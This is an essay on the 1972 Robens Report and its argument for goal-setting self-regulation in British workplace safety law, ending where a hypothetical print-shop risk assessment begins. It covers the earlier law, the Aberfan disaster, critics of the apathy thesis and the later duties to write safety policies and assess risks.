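# The Robens Report and the origins of goal-setting self-regulation in British workplace safety law

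## British workplace safety law before 1972 and the committee that reviewed it

The Robens Report, formally *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), presented the findings of a British committee of inquiry under Lord Robens, a former trade union official and Labour minister who ran the nationalised coal industry through the 1960s. The committee reviewed the law that protected people at work from accidents and disease, and concluded that there was too much of it, that much of it was of the wrong kind, and that employers and workers should do more themselves to prevent both. Parliament put much of this argument into the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which is still in force. Ashton (2022) notes in *Why Robens?* that many other countries have since adopted or adapted the system.

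The reform depended on a distinction between prescriptive and goal-setting law. A prescriptive rule names the precaution an employer must take. For example, the Factories Act 1961 required secure fencing around every dangerous part of any machinery. Goal-setting law states the required result and leaves the method to the firm. Most British safety law before 1974 was prescriptive, but an Act of 1906 on chemical fumes required factories to use "the best practicable means" of preventing offensive discharges, and the chief inspector published standards that would normally satisfy this duty. The Asbestos Regulations 1969 were similar, with the figures for acceptable dust levels in a separate technical note.

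The committee wanted more law that set objectives rather than methods. It reasoned in paragraph 138 that methods go out of date faster than objectives, so the detail belongs in documents that officials can easily change. It conceded that a vague duty leaves firms unsure what they have to do. It also had good evidence that prescriptive rules could work. After regulations on power presses were introduced in 1965, reported accidents at the machines they covered fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971.

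### One hazard at a time

The first factory Act, in 1802, dealt with pauper children whom mill owners had brought from the south of England to work in country cotton mills. It limited apprentices' hours, set loose standards for heating, lighting and ventilation, and left enforcement to visitors appointed by local magistrates. Many magistrates had no interest in factories or were too close to the mill owners, and the Act largely failed. Parliament made several more attempts before it found a system that worked in the Act of 1833, which created four inspectors who answered to central government and could enter any mill.

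The law then expanded one trade or hazard at a time. Mines had their own legislation from 1842. Parliament first required machinery to be fenced in 1844, because women's clothing was catching in it. Potteries and match factories came under factory law in 1864, and explosives got a separate Act in 1875. Farm workers, with small exceptions, were not covered until 1952, and the physical conditions of shop work stayed largely outside the law until 1963. By the 1890s it was clear that Acts of Parliament could not deal with the details of each industrial process, so Parliament let the Home Secretary make special regulations, which also multiplied.

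Sidney Webb, the economist and social reformer, described this piecemeal approach in 1910, in a passage that the committee quoted in paragraph 22: "Each successive statute aimed at remedying a single ascertained evil." He meant this partly as praise, since he thought it typical of English practice that nobody let logic or consistency delay a remedy for a proven wrong. The committee accepted that high standards of protection had accompanied this method, but it objected that such law needs an addition for every new problem, and that the additions tend to come after people have died. For example, a fire that killed eight people at Eastwood Mills in Keighley shaped the fire provisions of the Factories Act 1959.

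By 1970 there were nine groups of statutes, covering factories, commercial premises, mines and quarries, agriculture, explosives, petroleum, nuclear installations, radioactive substances and industrial emissions. Nearly 500 subordinate instruments (regulations and orders that ministers make under an Act) supported them. In England five government departments and seven inspectorates shared the administration, and local authorities also did a good deal of it. The Factory Inspectorate, the largest of the seven, had an authorised strength of 714 in 1971 for some 206,700 premises, excluding construction sites.

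Coverage was uneven. Different parts of one chemical works might come under four Acts. On the railways, factory inspectors were responsible for signal boxes and local authorities for shops and offices. About five million people in places such as schools, hospitals, airports and road haulage depots had no statutory protection. Christopher Sirrs's *Accidents and Apathy* (2015) puts the number at eight million, based on a later official source.

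A good part of the law was also obsolete. The Felt Hats Manufacture Regulations 1902 and the File-Cutting by Hand Regulations 1903 were still in force, as were rules of 1921 for a lead-making process that nobody used any more. The Chemical Works Regulations dated from 1922, before the modern petrochemical industry existed. New regulations under the Factories Act took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one set took fifteen. Faults that the courts exposed could last much longer. In 1897 judges held that the duty to fence a machine was meant to keep the worker's body out of it, not to stop fragments from flying out. Parliament had still not amended the duty when the committee reported.

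The committee's main illustration of divided responsibility was an explosion at Dudgeons Wharf, on the Isle of Dogs in London. Contractors there were demolishing empty tanks that had held myrcene oil, and someone asked the fire brigade for advice. Fire officers thought the site might legally be a factory and therefore the Factory Inspectorate's responsibility. The factory inspector who came was unsure whether the Factories Act or a set of construction regulations applied, and referred the question upwards. The government's explosives inspectors were not involved, because the petroleum legislation did not cover myrcene. Two weeks later, with the legal question still unresolved, a tank exploded. The explosion, on 17 July 1969, killed five firefighters and a construction worker, according to London Fire Brigade's *Firefighters commemorated at 50th anniversary of Dudgeon's Wharf tragedy* (2019).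 The committee argued that officials had spent their time on which statute applied when the urgent question was who knew enough to advise, but it was careful not to blame the deaths on the legal confusion.

### The accident record

When the committee sat, about 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Great Britain and about half a million were injured. About 23 million working days a year were lost to injury and disease. The figure for deaths is an underestimate because it excludes industrial disease, for which the state made 788 awards of death benefit in 1970, and many fatal accidents among the fifth of the workforce that safety legislation did not cover.

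The annual death rate from accidents among factory workers fell from 17.5 per 100,000 in the first decade of the twentieth century to an average of 4.5 over 1961–1970. But the number of factory deaths seemed to stop falling in the 1960s, with 368 in 1961, 372 in 1966 and 325 in 1970. Accidents reported under the Factories Act, fatal and non-fatal, rose from about 192,500 in 1961 to about 322,400 in 1969. The committee wondered in paragraph 17 whether Britain had reached "some sort of plateau".

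The statistics give that idea only moderate support. Deaths across all the industries in the committee's table fell by a third over the decade, from 1,463 to 985. About a third of that fall came in mines and quarries, where the coal industry was shrinking, so it is hard to say how much safer the work had become. The rise in reported accidents is even weaker evidence. Sirrs recounts that a government survey begun in 1962 found firms were reporting fewer than 60 per cent of the accidents they were supposed to report. Officials then pressed them to do better, so some of the increase may be due to better reporting. The committee knew the figures were poor, and it also pointed to hazards that were growing quickly, such as new chemicals and the storage of flammable materials in quantities unheard of ten years earlier. Asbestosis, a lung disease that can appear long after exposure to asbestos dust,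 killed 112 people in 1968.

### The committee and its inquiry

The government had already tried once to modernise the law. In December 1967 the Ministry of Labour published proposals to merge and revise the two biggest Acts, one covering factories and the other offices and shops. More than 300 organisations sent comments. After two years of meetings, officials doubted whether the new law would differ much in kind from the existing one. On 29 May 1970 Barbara Castle, the Labour Secretary of State for Employment and Productivity, appointed an outside committee. According to Sirrs, she did so largely to break the deadlock.

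Victor Feather, the general secretary of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), suggested Robens as chairman. The vice-chairman was John Wood, a law professor. The other members were George Beeby, from industry; Sydney Robinson, from the trade unions; Mervyn Pike, a Conservative MP; Sir Brian Windeyer, a radiologist; and Anne Shaw, a management consultant. Castle asked them to review the provision for people's safety and health at work, and to say whether the main statutes or industry's voluntary efforts needed to change. She also asked them to consider whether the public needed more protection from industrial hazards. The remit excluded transport workers on the move and general environmental pollution.

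Labour lost the general election three weeks later, so the committee first met under a Conservative government, on 23 June. Over two years it held formal meetings on 48 days, received written evidence from 183 organisations and individuals, and heard 38 of them in person. Each member accompanied inspectors to factories, mines and farms, and the committee travelled to Canada, West Germany, Sweden and the United States. It also commissioned eleven reviews of research.

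It is unclear how far the committee's evidence-gathering shaped its conclusions. Sirrs, who worked through the committee's archive, found that the Department of Employment supplied its secretariat and many of its early background papers, and that the final report echoed some of these closely. By January 1971, about seven months in, the members had already settled on a single Act for all employees and agreed that legislation alone could achieve only a limited amount. They seem to have quickly dismissed the TUC's case for more inspectors and heavier fines. Robens himself wrote in *Human Engineering* (1970) that the need for inspectors and enforcement would virtually disappear once managements saw safety as part of efficiency. Ashton likewise concludes that ministers knew what kind of change they wanted before the inquiry began. The evidence-gathering did show how much support the plan had,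 but it was hardly an independent test of the idea, already common among factory inspectors, that too many rules made people apathetic about safety.

### Robens and Aberfan

Robens chaired the National Coal Board, the state body that owned the mines, when one of its waste tips slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan on 21 October 1966 and buried a junior school. The slide killed 144 people, 116 of them children, according to Glamorgan Archives' *The Aberfan Tribunal*.

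A tribunal under Lord Justice Edmund Davies sat for 77 days. Its first finding was that "Blame for the disaster rests upon the National Coal Board". Its second, reproduced in Single Aspect's *Aberfan remembered*, was that the basic cause was the lack of any tipping policy. The Board had put the tip on top of springs marked on the Ordnance Survey map and kept using it after a slide in 1963. Merthyr council had written to the Board about the danger to the school.

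The tribunal also criticised how the Board, and Robens in particular, behaved after the disaster. When he reached Aberfan, he announced that an unknown spring had caused the slide, though villagers had known of it all their lives. The Board then contested liability through most of the hearings. Robens conceded that it was at fault only when he gave evidence in the final days, and the Board's own lawyers asked the tribunal to disregard what he had said. In *Lessons from the Aberfan Disaster and Its Aftermath*, the political scientist Iain McLean (2009) draws on government papers released in 1997 to show that Robens settled the wording of both his letter offering to resign and the minister's letter refusing the offer. Nobody faced prosecution. McLean calls the later choice of Robens to lead a safety inquiry "beyond satire", but accepts that most people consider the 1974 Act a success. Feather's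 recommendation suggests that union leaders, at least, still trusted Robens.

Apart from the question of Robens's fitness, Aberfan supports one part of the committee's argument and challenges another. No British law dealt with the safety of tips, and the slide was not even a notifiable accident, because it had killed no colliery workers. Parliament responded with the Mines and Quarries (Tips) Act 1969, which the Law Commission's *Regulating Coal Tip Safety in Wales* identifies as the first British legislation on the stability of mining waste. This is a fair example of the committee's complaint that law came only after a disaster. But the Coal Board, a very large organisation with its own engineers, had been free to work out how to tip safely and had not done so. Any case for relying on firms to find and control their own risks has to address that failure.

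### From report to Act

The report came out on 19 July 1972. The Conservative government welcomed its broad aims, and nearly a hundred organisations responded to the government's consultation. When the House of Lords debated the report some months later, the Liberal peer Lord Avebury said it could bring the greatest revolution in the law on workers' safety since 1833. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, Lord Drumalbyn, speaking for the government, called the committee a "joint venture" because one party had appointed it and the other would have to carry out its proposals. He reported a good deal of agreement on the main ideas. The TUC and the employers' body, the Confederation of British Industry, disagreed on particular points but wrote jointly to the employment secretary asking for early legislation.

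Both parties also contributed to the legislation. The Conservatives lost office after the February 1974 election, and Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act in July under a new Labour government. The Act extended protection to virtually all workers. A Health and Safety Commission, with members from both unions and employers, took over policy and rule-making from government departments, and from 1975 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) brought most of the inspectors together. The old statutes remained in force at first. The committee had proposed keeping them until new regulations and codes could replace them, area by area, and had suggested a target of perhaps one year for the whole job.

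## The argument that too many rules breed apathy

The committee had a deeper complaint about the law than its age and untidiness. It thought the quantity of rules was itself a danger, because people who live under detailed rules come to regard safety as the business of whoever writes and enforces them. It made this argument in paragraphs 13 and 28 to 41 of the Robens Report, in five steps:

1. Apathy is the main cause of accidents at work.
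2. Serious accidents are rare in any one person's experience, so people do not learn caution from experience and someone has to foster it.
3. A mass of rules from outside teaches employers and workers that safety is somebody else's job.
4. Most accidents break no specific rule.
5. There should therefore be fewer rules, and more responsibility for the people who create the risks and those who work with them.

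The committee cited no research for its claim about apathy. In paragraph 13 its members called apathy "the most important single reason for accidents at work" and wrote that two years of deliberation had left them in no doubt. They did not define the word there, but they later applied it to directors as well as the shop floor, so they seem to have meant something like not caring enough about safety to act. If the word is that broad, almost any preventable accident is a case of apathy, and calling apathy the main cause explains little.

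The point about rarity is more convincing. At the death rate of the 1960s, a factory with 1,000 employees would have a fatal accident about once every 22 years, and many of its managers would never see one. Diseases that appear long after exposure are even harder to notice. The committee concluded that awareness must come from deliberate effort at every level of a firm, through training, information, publicity and, where necessary, legal sanctions.

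But the rarity of accidents explains apathy however many regulations there are, because a foreman who has never seen a serious accident may grow careless. If anything, this favours rules, since a rule can require him to guard against an accident he has never seen. The case for having less law therefore depends on the other two claims, about how few accidents involve a breach and how rules affect attitudes.

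### Accidents that broke no rule

The committee's figures were about breaches of regulations. It said in paragraph 30 that about four-fifths of the accidents reported under the Factories Act had simple causes, such as handling materials, falling, striking against objects or misusing hand tools. Inspectors called the main types the "Big Five", and Sirrs puts their share in 1962 at almost two-thirds. An unnamed source had told the committee that perhaps one in six of these common accidents involved a breach of a specific regulation.

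It had better evidence from the construction industry. In 1966 a team of factory inspectors monitored 140 building sites for six months, during which 270 reportable accidents happened. The inspectors thought only 50 of them, or 19 per cent, were due to clear breaches of regulations. They also judged that more regulations would not have helped, because most accidents came from habits of work, untidy sites and human error.

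These figures show less than they seem to, partly because they leave out the accidents that the rules prevented. If every factory fenced its machines perfectly and injuries from moving parts stopped, none of the remaining accidents would involve a breach of the fencing rules, and a careless reader might conclude that fencing had little to do with safety. A low share of breaches could therefore mean either that the rules were working well or that they dealt with the wrong hazards. The committee itself quoted the chief inspector of factories, who wrote in his report for 1969 that physical safeguards were now preventing a very large number of accidents.

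The other problem with this argument is that the lack of a rule can be a reason to write one. Before 1970, a farmer whose tractor overturned had broken no rule by driving it without a safety cab. The Ministry of Agriculture responded with the Agriculture (Tractor Cabs) Regulations 1967, which took effect in 1970. The committee found the ministry's reasoning persuasive and the overseas evidence for such rules impressive.

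The inspectors in the 1966 survey considered whether new rules would help, and their view deserves weight because they had observed the sites. But site managers have considerable control over untidiness and work habits. Sirrs (2016), in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*, quotes an estimate by John Plumbe, the chief inspector in 1969, that in "perhaps 50 per cent" of accidents no reasonably practicable physical precaution would have made a difference. Plumbe attributed many of the rest to poor housekeeping, which efficient managers could improve.

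Plumbe's estimate of half and the committee's of one in six are both rough guesses, and they do not cover quite the same accidents. Together, though, they suggest that firms could have prevented many accidents that no specific rule required them to prevent. The committee wanted firms to prevent these accidents on their own initiative. The figures could equally support an argument for more rules, or for a general duty that applies where no specific rule does, which the committee also proposed.

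The figures better support a more modest complaint in paragraphs 30 and 31. The law contained a great deal on machine guards, lighting and ventilation, and very little on training, consultation with workers or monitoring a firm's safety record. That is a reason to change what the law covers, but it does not show that there was too much law.

### What rules do to attitudes

The committee's argument depends on the claim that rules breed apathy, but this claim had the least evidence behind it. In paragraph 28 the committee pointed to the mass of orders and regulations, with 107 new ones under the Factories Act alone since 1960. It said this had an "all-pervading psychological effect", and that people had learned to think of safety as primarily a matter of detailed rules from outside. Its members had met this reaction many times during the inquiry, for example in witnesses who thought that more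 frequent visits by inspectors would raise standards. But people can want more inspections because they think inspections work, and can still take responsibility for safety themselves.

Other observations fit the committee's argument. Sirrs quotes T. W. McCullough, the chief inspector in 1961, complaining that many employers "appear to rely on H.M. Inspectors" to deal with safety problems in their works. The committee also thought that requiring firms to appoint safety officers, as the law did in parts of shipbuilding and construction, could lead other people in the firm to act as though they had less responsibility themselves. These are the impressions of people who knew industry well, but nobody seems to have tested them.

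The committee could have tested this argument by comparing workplaces covered by safety statutes with those that were not, such as schools, hospitals and road haulage depots. If the law bred apathy, people in the uncovered workplaces should have been more alert to danger, allowing for the different risks they faced. The committee offered no such comparison when it made the argument, and it recommended bringing the uncovered workplaces under the law.

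Accident rates also differed between firms under the same law. The committee visited one company whose accident rate was about a fifth of the rate for its industry. The company held monthly safety meetings in every department, audited its own precautions and paid new employees a bonus when they passed a safety test. This is only one firm, but it supports the committee's view that management matters a great deal. It also counts against the idea that the law made apathy hard to avoid, because the company faced the same mass of rules as its competitors.

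The history of safety committees, in which managers and workers discuss hazards, is stronger evidence against the claim. From 1956 a national advisory council of unions and employers urged firms to set them up voluntarily. A 1964 survey found that the number in the largest firms had fallen. In 1966 the Ministry of Labour threatened to legislate, and by 1969 the total had risen by 69 per cent, from 5,826 to 9,847. Sirrs concludes that voluntary effort alone had demonstrably failed. The count does not measure what the new committees achieved, but the threat of legislation did get employers to act.

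Employers had made the slightly different argument that compulsion would encourage firms to meet the legal requirement and go no further. Robens held a similar view. Ashton quotes him as writing in *Human Engineering* that safety law made managers resentful and kept their attention on its minimum requirements. This argument is easier to believe than the claim that rules make people stop caring, and it may well be true of some firms. But it supports adding a broad duty to the rules better than it supports removing them, since a firm that does only the minimum will do less if the minimum falls.

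Later critics of safety law have blamed it for almost the opposite of apathy. In *Safety regulation*, Hale, Borys and Adams describe a strong political consensus in several countries that such law encourages risk aversion and petty bureaucracy. Rules might make some people careless and others too cautious, but either claim needs evidence about particular rules and people.

### The power press regulations

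The committee's own counterexample was the fall in power press accidents after the Power Presses Regulations 1965. Power presses stamp and shape metal, and accidents at them were usually serious and often meant an amputation. By 1971 the reported number of accidents was 68 per cent lower than in 1964. In paragraph 144 the committee accepted that nobody could demonstrate a direct causal connection, but it called the figures strong prima facie evidence that regulations can be effective in certain circumstances.

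The overall accident figures strengthen that evidence. Firms reported 268,648 accidents under the Factories Act in 1964, according to Sirrs. The Labour MP Neil Kinnock told the Commons there were 268,000 in 1971, apparently counting the same kinds of accident (Hansard, 1973). The total rose and then fell in between, but it ended about where it began, while accidents at presses fell by two-thirds. A general improvement in factory safety therefore does not explain the fall in press accidents. A drop in the number of presses might explain part of it, but the committee did not give a rate per machine.

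If more rules made people care less, a new set of rules would probably do little good even at the machines it covered. A defender of the committee could reply that the harm comes from the total volume of rules, so the 1965 regulations could have protected press operators while adding slightly to a general habit of leaving safety to the state. This may be true, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because the success of any one rule could never count against it.

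The committee gave a better answer in paragraph 146, where it said the choice between a regulation and a voluntary code should depend partly on whether the problem and its remedy can be described precisely, and whether either is likely to change. By this test, a regulation suits a power press well but not a cluttered building site, which may be why the inspectors of 1966 saw little use in more regulations for building sites. The test is a sensible way to decide which hazards need detailed rules, and it does not depend on any theory about apathy.

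### Unreported accidents

Some of the best evidence about employers' attitudes came from two surveys of accident reporting. The first, from 1962, showed how many accidents firms were failing to report. Two ministries compared firms' reports under the Factories Act with workers' claims for industrial injuries benefit, adjusting for injuries that firms did not have to report.

The government sent a leaflet to factory occupiers and ran a second survey in 1964. Sirrs reports little progress, with 40 per cent of notifiable accidents still unreported. The figure was 50 per cent in factories with fewer than 100 workers, which employed a third of the factory workforce. Sirrs adds in the later work that it was 70 per cent for accidents to young people in construction.

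These surveys partly support the committee. Indifference was common, since many employers either did not know about a basic legal duty or ignored it. But the results fit badly with the idea that employers had come to rely on the state. An employer who expected inspectors to look after safety would have had good reason to tell them about accidents. The failure to report looks more like neglect of a rule that carried little risk of punishment. Kinnersly (1973) reports in *Hazards* that the authorities prosecuted only 70 firms for this offence in 1971.

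Under-reporting also weakens the committee's estimate that one in six common accidents involved a breach, which presumably came from accidents that firms had reported. If the firms that did not report accidents also broke more safety rules, the true proportion was higher, though it is impossible to say by how much. The committee was also proposing to give more responsibility to employers in general, including those who had failed to report accidents.

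### Cost and production pressure

The claim that there was too much law persuaded many people. According to Hansard's *Safety and health at work*, one speaker in the Lords debate thought the report would convince nearly all its readers of this. Critics objected mainly to the committee's account of the causes of apathy.

Kinnock agreed that apathy was widespread, but told the Commons in May 1973 that blaming it on the law was "like saying that the crutch has made the cripple". He thought apathy persisted because it was cheaper than action. Precautions cost money and could slow work, while insurance covered employers against injured workers' claims for damages. Fines were also low and prosecutions rare. The maximum fine under the Factories Acts was £300 and the average in 1970 was £40. In 1971 there was one prosecution for every 200 reported accidents.

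Kinnock also quoted a research paper that R. W. Rideout had written for the committee. Rideout thought the Factory Inspectorate had gone beyond moderate enforcement to "a stage that is not enforcement at all". If he was right, Britain had many rules but little outside control in practice, so its accident record could not show that outside control had reached its limits.

Pat Kinnersly, who also wrote the workers' handbook *The Hazards of Work*, argued that people died because prevention cost money, not because of a lack of knowledge about how to prevent accidents. Kinnersly took examples from large construction projects. In December 1970 a welder fell to his death on a chemical plant site at Baglan Bay. A Mr Green of the contractor, Babcock and Wilcox, said that the company would ideally have scaffolded the whole length, but that the cost ruled this out.

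Kinnersly's longest example was the Anchor steelworks project at Scunthorpe. In the autumn of 1972 shop stewards there listed 80 major hazards, including missing guard rails around floor openings, and confronted the chairman of the British Steel Corporation with the list when he visited. On 13 November Larry Leonard, who was 17, fell 37 feet through an unguarded opening and became the sixth person to die on the project in 20 months. Kinnersly called the opening illegal. The workers there were not apathetic, and the problem was that people had ignored the law. Kinnersly was a campaigner and chose cases to suit the argument, so they are weak evidence about accidents in general, but they show that a firm can know about a danger and still leave it alone. A company that considers scaffolding and rejects it because of the cost has made a decision, though the committee might have called that apathy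 too.

In their 1973 pamphlet *Safety or Profit*, the sociologists Theo Nichols and Pete Armstrong looked for accidents at a large firm with progressive managers, a well-developed safety organisation and safety-conscious workers. According to the apathy argument, such a firm should have had few accidents, but it had plenty, as Housden (1974) recounts in a review also titled *Safety or Profit*. Nichols and Armstrong described five typical accidents in the workers' own words and traced each to the constant pressure for production. They argued that the committee's approach would leave this pressure less restrained.

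Five accidents at one firm are too few to show how often production pressure is to blame, but a larger study also linked it to accidents. The National Institute of Industrial Psychology examined more than 2,000 accidents and published its results in 1971, while the committee was sitting. According to Codrington (1985), in *A Study of Safety Representation in Mining and Construction*, the institute concluded that safe working was always in conflict with other aims and that accidents arose out of the continuous pressures of production.

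Codrington also reviewed the psychological research on attitudes and accidents, and found it conflicting and inconclusive. The one clear result was that attitudes affect how many accidents people report and how long they stay off work afterwards. Nichols and Armstrong had dismissed the committee's account of accidents as "purely homespun psychology". Codrington was slightly less dismissive, and thought apathy more credible as a reason people fail to take precautions than as a direct cause of accidents. But this explanation still left out the choices people make between safety and other things they want. For example, workers on bonus schemes tend to give up safe methods when they have to work faster to earn a satisfactory wage.

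The critics disagreed with the committee partly over its belief that employers and workers share an interest in safety. If they largely do, better information and more attention from directors should prevent many accidents. But if firms often put cost and output ahead of safety, they may need outside pressure even when everyone in them would prefer to be safe.

Lawyers also criticised the report. Anthony Woolf titled his 1973 article in the *Industrial Law Journal* "Robens Report—The Wrong Approach". Robert Baldwin argued in *Rules and Government* (1995) that the committee's desire for cooperation had distorted its view of rules and enforcement and made it "almost a starry-eyed one" (quoted in Sirrs).

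### Whether the committee blamed workers

Some critics have read the emphasis on apathy as a way of blaming injured workers. There was a precedent for blaming them. Esbester (2014), in *The Health and Safety at Work Act, 40 years on*, describes how safety education after 1913 concentrated on workers' supposed carelessness and ignored things they could hardly control, such as factory layout. Ashton notes that Robens had also written, in *Human Engineering*, that "very often the incapacitated man is responsible for his own personal tragedy".

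The report itself is harder on managers. The committee wrote in paragraph 46 that if indifference and apathy were the greatest obstacles, "employers must first look to their own attitudes". It added that good intentions in the boardroom were useless if managers lower down thought only about production. It also complained that too many firms treated accidents as matters of chance and too few had tried to find the causes or count the costs. Sirrs concludes that the committee held management at least as responsible as workers. Kinnock's own figures support that judgement. Between 1967 and 1971, managements were wholly to blame for one accident in three and partly to blame for three in four.

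So the charge of blaming the victim is mostly unfair. The objection about cost still holds, however, because a director who sincerely cares about safety still has to finish a contract on time and at the agreed price.

Sirrs also shows that the apathy argument came largely from the factory inspectors. Through the 1960s successive chief inspectors said that the law could do little to prevent common accidents. R. K. Christy, for instance, said that no law could stop one man "dropping something on another man's head". In July 1970 Plumbe, one of the first people to address the committee, said that the inspectors' enforcement work was bringing diminishing returns. That November the committee's secretariat summarised the inspectors' belief that a mass of detailed law might inhibit the growth of self-help in industry. The committee made almost the same argument in paragraph 28.

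The inspectors' opinion was valuable because few people had seen inside so many factories. But there were far too few inspectors to enforce the law strictly, which gave them a reason to believe that strict enforcement would do no good. Kinnock suspected something of the kind, and called their advisory role an expedient that the shortage of inspectors had forced on them. C. R. Dale of the TUC disagreed with the inspectors, telling the committee in August 1970 that there was too little enforcement, that there were not too many regulations, and that specific laws were easier to enforce than general ones. The committee sided with the inspectors, but it had little evidence that could have settled the question.

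### The case for fewer rules without apathy

The committee also had a simpler argument for relying on firms, which does not depend on how rules affect people's attitudes. Kinnock counted just over 1,000 inspectors for 1.25 million establishments. As the committee observed in paragraph 44, accidents happen every day on the shop floor, so only influences that operate there continuously can prevent them. An inspector who visits once in several years cannot provide that influence, so managers and workers will have to do most of the prevention, whatever the law says.

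This is a strong reason to want competent, well-organised firms but a weaker one to have fewer rules, because a firm can follow a clear rule every day without an inspector present, as the users of power presses seem to have done. The committee recognised the worry that its proposals might weaken protection. In paragraph 148 of the Robens Report, it denied "advocating a slacker approach" and said that officials could concentrate on the serious problems if industry dealt with more of its own. The Labour peer Lady Summerskill was not reassured. Esbester quotes her as saying that the report would bring rejoicing to "every irresponsible employer of labour" who used the voluntary approach to escape his obligations.

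## What the committee meant by self-regulation

In the Robens Report, self-regulation means that firms and their workers find and control the dangers in their own work, within a framework of law. The committee gave no one-line definition, but chapter 2 describes what it expected a self-regulating firm to do. The idea is older than the report. Ashton points to a passage about the first alkali inspector, who dealt with fumes from chemical works and was encouraging "industrial self-regulation" in the 1870s.

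The committee expected most self-regulation to take place within individual firms, but it sometimes applied the term to whole industries. It admired a safety foundation in the Swedish construction industry, which was funded by a levy on employers and ran 17 regional offices with technical and medical sections.

### Awareness, responsibility and assessment

Paragraph 45 gives three conditions a firm must meet to regulate itself. Its people must be aware that safety matters, they must know who is responsible for what, and the firm must assess its dangers methodically and act on what it finds.

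Safety awareness was mainly the board's job. Directors control the money and set the priorities, and the committee thought everyone below would follow their example. If the board asks only about output, a manager in direct charge of the work has little reason to delay a job that looks unsafe.

The committee wanted companies to run safety as they ran production or marketing, with one director answerable for it and a line of command down to the shop floor. It had the impression that this line usually stopped in middle management, and that responsibility above that point was vague. Supervisors, at the bottom of the line, could see whether precautions were working. Wherever the committee found outstanding safety arrangements, in Britain or abroad, it also found well-trained supervisors who had to answer for what happened in their area.

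The safety adviser's role was to support line managers with expert knowledge, much as a personnel officer would, while the managers remained responsible for safe working. British factories had at most about 1,500 full-time safety officers and perhaps two or three thousand part-time ones. Some were senior professionals, but others did little more than keep records, hand out protective clothing and investigate accidents. The committee hoped that more future senior managers would spend part of their careers in the job.

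Methodical assessment was the biggest change from ordinary practice, because most firms waited for an injury and then dealt with its cause. The committee preferred an approach that the American safety writer H. W. Heinrich had set out in 1931, which also considered accidents that hurt nobody. If a crate falls from a hoist onto an empty floor, the firm can learn as much about the hoist as it would from an injury. Assessment would show the board what accidents cost and give line managers procedures to follow, such as safety clearances for new equipment. It would also make the adviser more important, because firms would need someone who knew the techniques.

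The committee reported that accidents had fallen dramatically at some firms after they introduced planned safety programmes. It named Esso's refinery at Fawley and British Leyland's car plant at Longbridge, but gave no figures for either. Ashton observes that the committee generally found the practice it wanted to promote in large organisations that managed significant hazards. Such firms could afford specialists, so their success is weak evidence of what a small workshop would do.

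### The written safety policy

The committee thought that the best managements needed no persuading and that the law could help bring other firms up to their standard. In paragraph 72 it called for "small pressures in the right direction", and it proposed two.

One of the committee's proposals would have required employers with, say, ten or more workers to write down their safety policy and rules. Employees and visiting inspectors would be able to read the document, which would describe the firm's safety organisation, the duties of its safety officers, and arrangements for matters such as training and protective clothing. The committee left the form open because firms and their hazards varied, and it thought that writing the document might itself do some employers good. The proposal was uncontroversial. In February 1972 the TUC and the Confederation of British Industry had jointly called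 a written policy the "essential foundation-stone" of any effective safety organisation.

Parliament put the duty into the 1974 Act. Section 2, *General duties of employers to their employees*, requires employers to prepare a written statement of their general safety policy and the arrangements for carrying it out, revise it as often as appropriate, and bring it to the notice of all their employees. The duty took effect on 1 April 1975, according to Hansard's *Health and Safety*, before the government had settled who would be exempt. Hansard (1975) records a proposal to exempt employers with fewer than five employees, unless the workplace had safety representatives. Ministers made the exemption that autumn in *The Employers' Health and Safety Policy Statements (Exception) Regulations 1975*, without the condition about representatives. The threshold of five employees was half what the committee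 had suggested.

It is less clear whether the policies made anyone safer. In a 2022 paper, Kevin Myers, Ashton and other former HSE staff recall that the regulator at first refused to give businesses a template. It thought firms would benefit from thinking through their own policies, and feared they would copy a standard text and file it. It changed its mind after a government review of regulation in the early 1990s, and produced guidance mainly for small and medium-sized firms. Both positions were reasonable, because a template makes it easy to comply without thinking, but the owner of a small firm may not write anything useful without help. Ashton notes that the practical value of written policies in small businesses has been debated ever since.

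### Safety figures in directors' reports

The other small pressure was on company boards. Directors already had to report each year on matters such as political donations and, in some cases, exports. In paragraphs 75 and 76 the committee proposed that they also report accidents and industrial diseases among their employees, and what the company had done about them. It accepted that bare statistics could mislead and that the duty would not cover businesses that were not registered companies. But it expected directors to want to explain their figures, and thought that preparing the explanation would focus their attention on the subject.

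Section 79 of the 1974 Act gave ministers the power to require safety information in directors' reports, but they never used it. When an MP asked about it in April 1975, a minister replied that the Health and Safety Commission had other priorities and was not ready to consult (Hansard, 1975). Neil Kinnock asked again three years later, and the answer was that the minister was awaiting the Commission's advice (Hansard, 1978). A Conservative minister gave the same answer in 1979 and said in 1980 that he was still waiting (Hansard, 1979, 1980). Parliament repealed section 79 in 1985 when it consolidated company law, but an equivalent power remained in the Companies Act 1985, also unused, until 1996.

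HSE encouraged companies to report voluntarily and worked with the Institute of Directors on guidance for boards. The TUC later argued that this approach had failed, because after eight years of voluntary guidance 35 per cent of companies had boards that never put health and safety on the agenda. Only 31 per cent of boards set safety targets. The TUC was campaigning for legal duties on directors, and its figures cannot show whether compulsory reporting would have worked better. They do suggest that official guidance alone will not get many boards to take an interest in safety.

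### How assessment became a duty

The 1974 Act made the written policy compulsory but did not expressly require firms to assess their risks. Myers, Ashton and their colleagues regard assessment as implicit in the Act, which is reasonable, since an employer with a general duty to protect people needs to know what might hurt them. For years, though, the detail came mainly from guidance, such as HSE's *Successful Health and Safety Management* (1991). By then, regulations made in 1988 required employers to assess the risks from substances hazardous to health, but no such rule covered workplace risks in general.

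The general duty to assess risks came from the European Community's 1989 Framework Directive on safety at work. Britain implemented the directive mainly through the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1992, which came into force on 1 January 1993. Regulation 3 requires every employer to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to employees and anyone else the work might affect, to identify what the employer must do to comply with safety law. Employers must review the assessment if they have reason to think it is no longer valid, or if the work changes significantly. Those with five or more employees must record the main findings.

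The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 replaced the 1992 regulations and kept the duty to assess risks as regulation 3. Like the 1992 regulations, they also require employers, with narrow exceptions, to appoint competent people to help them comply. The committee had declined to recommend compulsory safety officers for all firms above a certain size, so the law became stricter on this point than the committee wanted.

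Myers, Ashton and their colleagues remark that the European Commission and many European countries preferred more prescriptive law than the committee had envisaged. The assessment duty is prescriptive in that every employer must carry out an assessment, but it leaves the choice of precautions largely to the employer, as the committee wanted.

### A risk assessment in a print shop

In a hypothetical print shop with six employees and one press, the two press operators clean the rollers and rubber blankets several times a day with solvent-soaked rags. The owner has to assess the risks of this work.

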